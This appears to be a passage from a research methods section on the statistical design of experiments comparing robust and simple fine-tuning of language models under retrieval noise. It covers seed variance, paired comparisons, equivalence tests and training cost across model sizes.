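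#### Repeated runs and paired questions

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the uncertainty in a score into data noise, which comes from using a limited number of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from randomness in the model's answers. A fine-tuning experiment has another source of uncertainty, because training the same model again can give a different result. When Howe and colleagues compared undefended classifiers of different sizes, they took the median over at least three random seeds.

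*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two versions question by question, which reduces the data noise. If both versions score about 43% on Natural Questions and differ in correctness on 10% of the questions, this comparison cuts the standard error of the difference between their scores from 0.75 points to 0.34.

Including the variation between training runs, the standard error of G is roughly

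√(d/n + 2s²/r),

where s is the standard deviation between runs and r is the number of runs per method. If s is half a point, which is only a guess, the standard error is 0.78 points with one run and 0.46 with five.

For six models evenly spaced in capability, the standard error of the fitted change in G from the weakest to the strongest is about 1.2 times the standard error of G for a single model. A true decline of 2 points would be 2.1 standard errors from zero with one run per method, which is borderline, and 3.6 standard errors from zero with five runs.

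These estimates may be optimistic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

#### Showing that there is no benefit

The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model to see how large a difference appears without any real effect. The equivalent for robust training would be to fine-tune a model twice with the simple method and measure the difference between the scores. If such runs often differ by a point, a one-point lead for a specialised method is weak evidence that the method is better.

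It also uses equivalence tests, in which the experimenter decides in advance how small a difference must be to count as negligible. If a developer would ignore any extra gain below 1 point, specialised training would count as unnecessary for a model only if the whole 95% confidence interval for G were below 1. With a standard error of 0.46, a measured gain of zero would pass, because the interval would run from −0.9 to 0.9.

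Even a measured gain of zero on WebQuestions would not pass. If two versions differed in correctness on 20% of its 278 questions, sampling variation in the questions alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points and a confidence interval more than 10 points wide.

#### Several kinds of noise

The experimenter should fit a separate line for each kind of noise, because an average could hide opposite trends. When Mazuryk and colleagues repeated the original power-of-noise experiment, adding 14 unrelated documents raised Llama 2's score by about 2 points, while adding 14 hard distractors lowered it by 15. The tests should also include ordinary search results that lack the answer, counterfactual passages and material from outside Wikipedia.

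Both training methods should use the same questions and documents, so the simple baseline for V-REx should be the version with β = 0.

Comparing two methods on six models, with five runs for each combination, would require 60 training runs. If cost rises in proportion to model size, the 32B and 72B models would account for about 90% of the cost in the Qwen2.5 family. Training the largest models only once or twice would save most of the money, but it would make the results least certain for the models that matter most to the claim.
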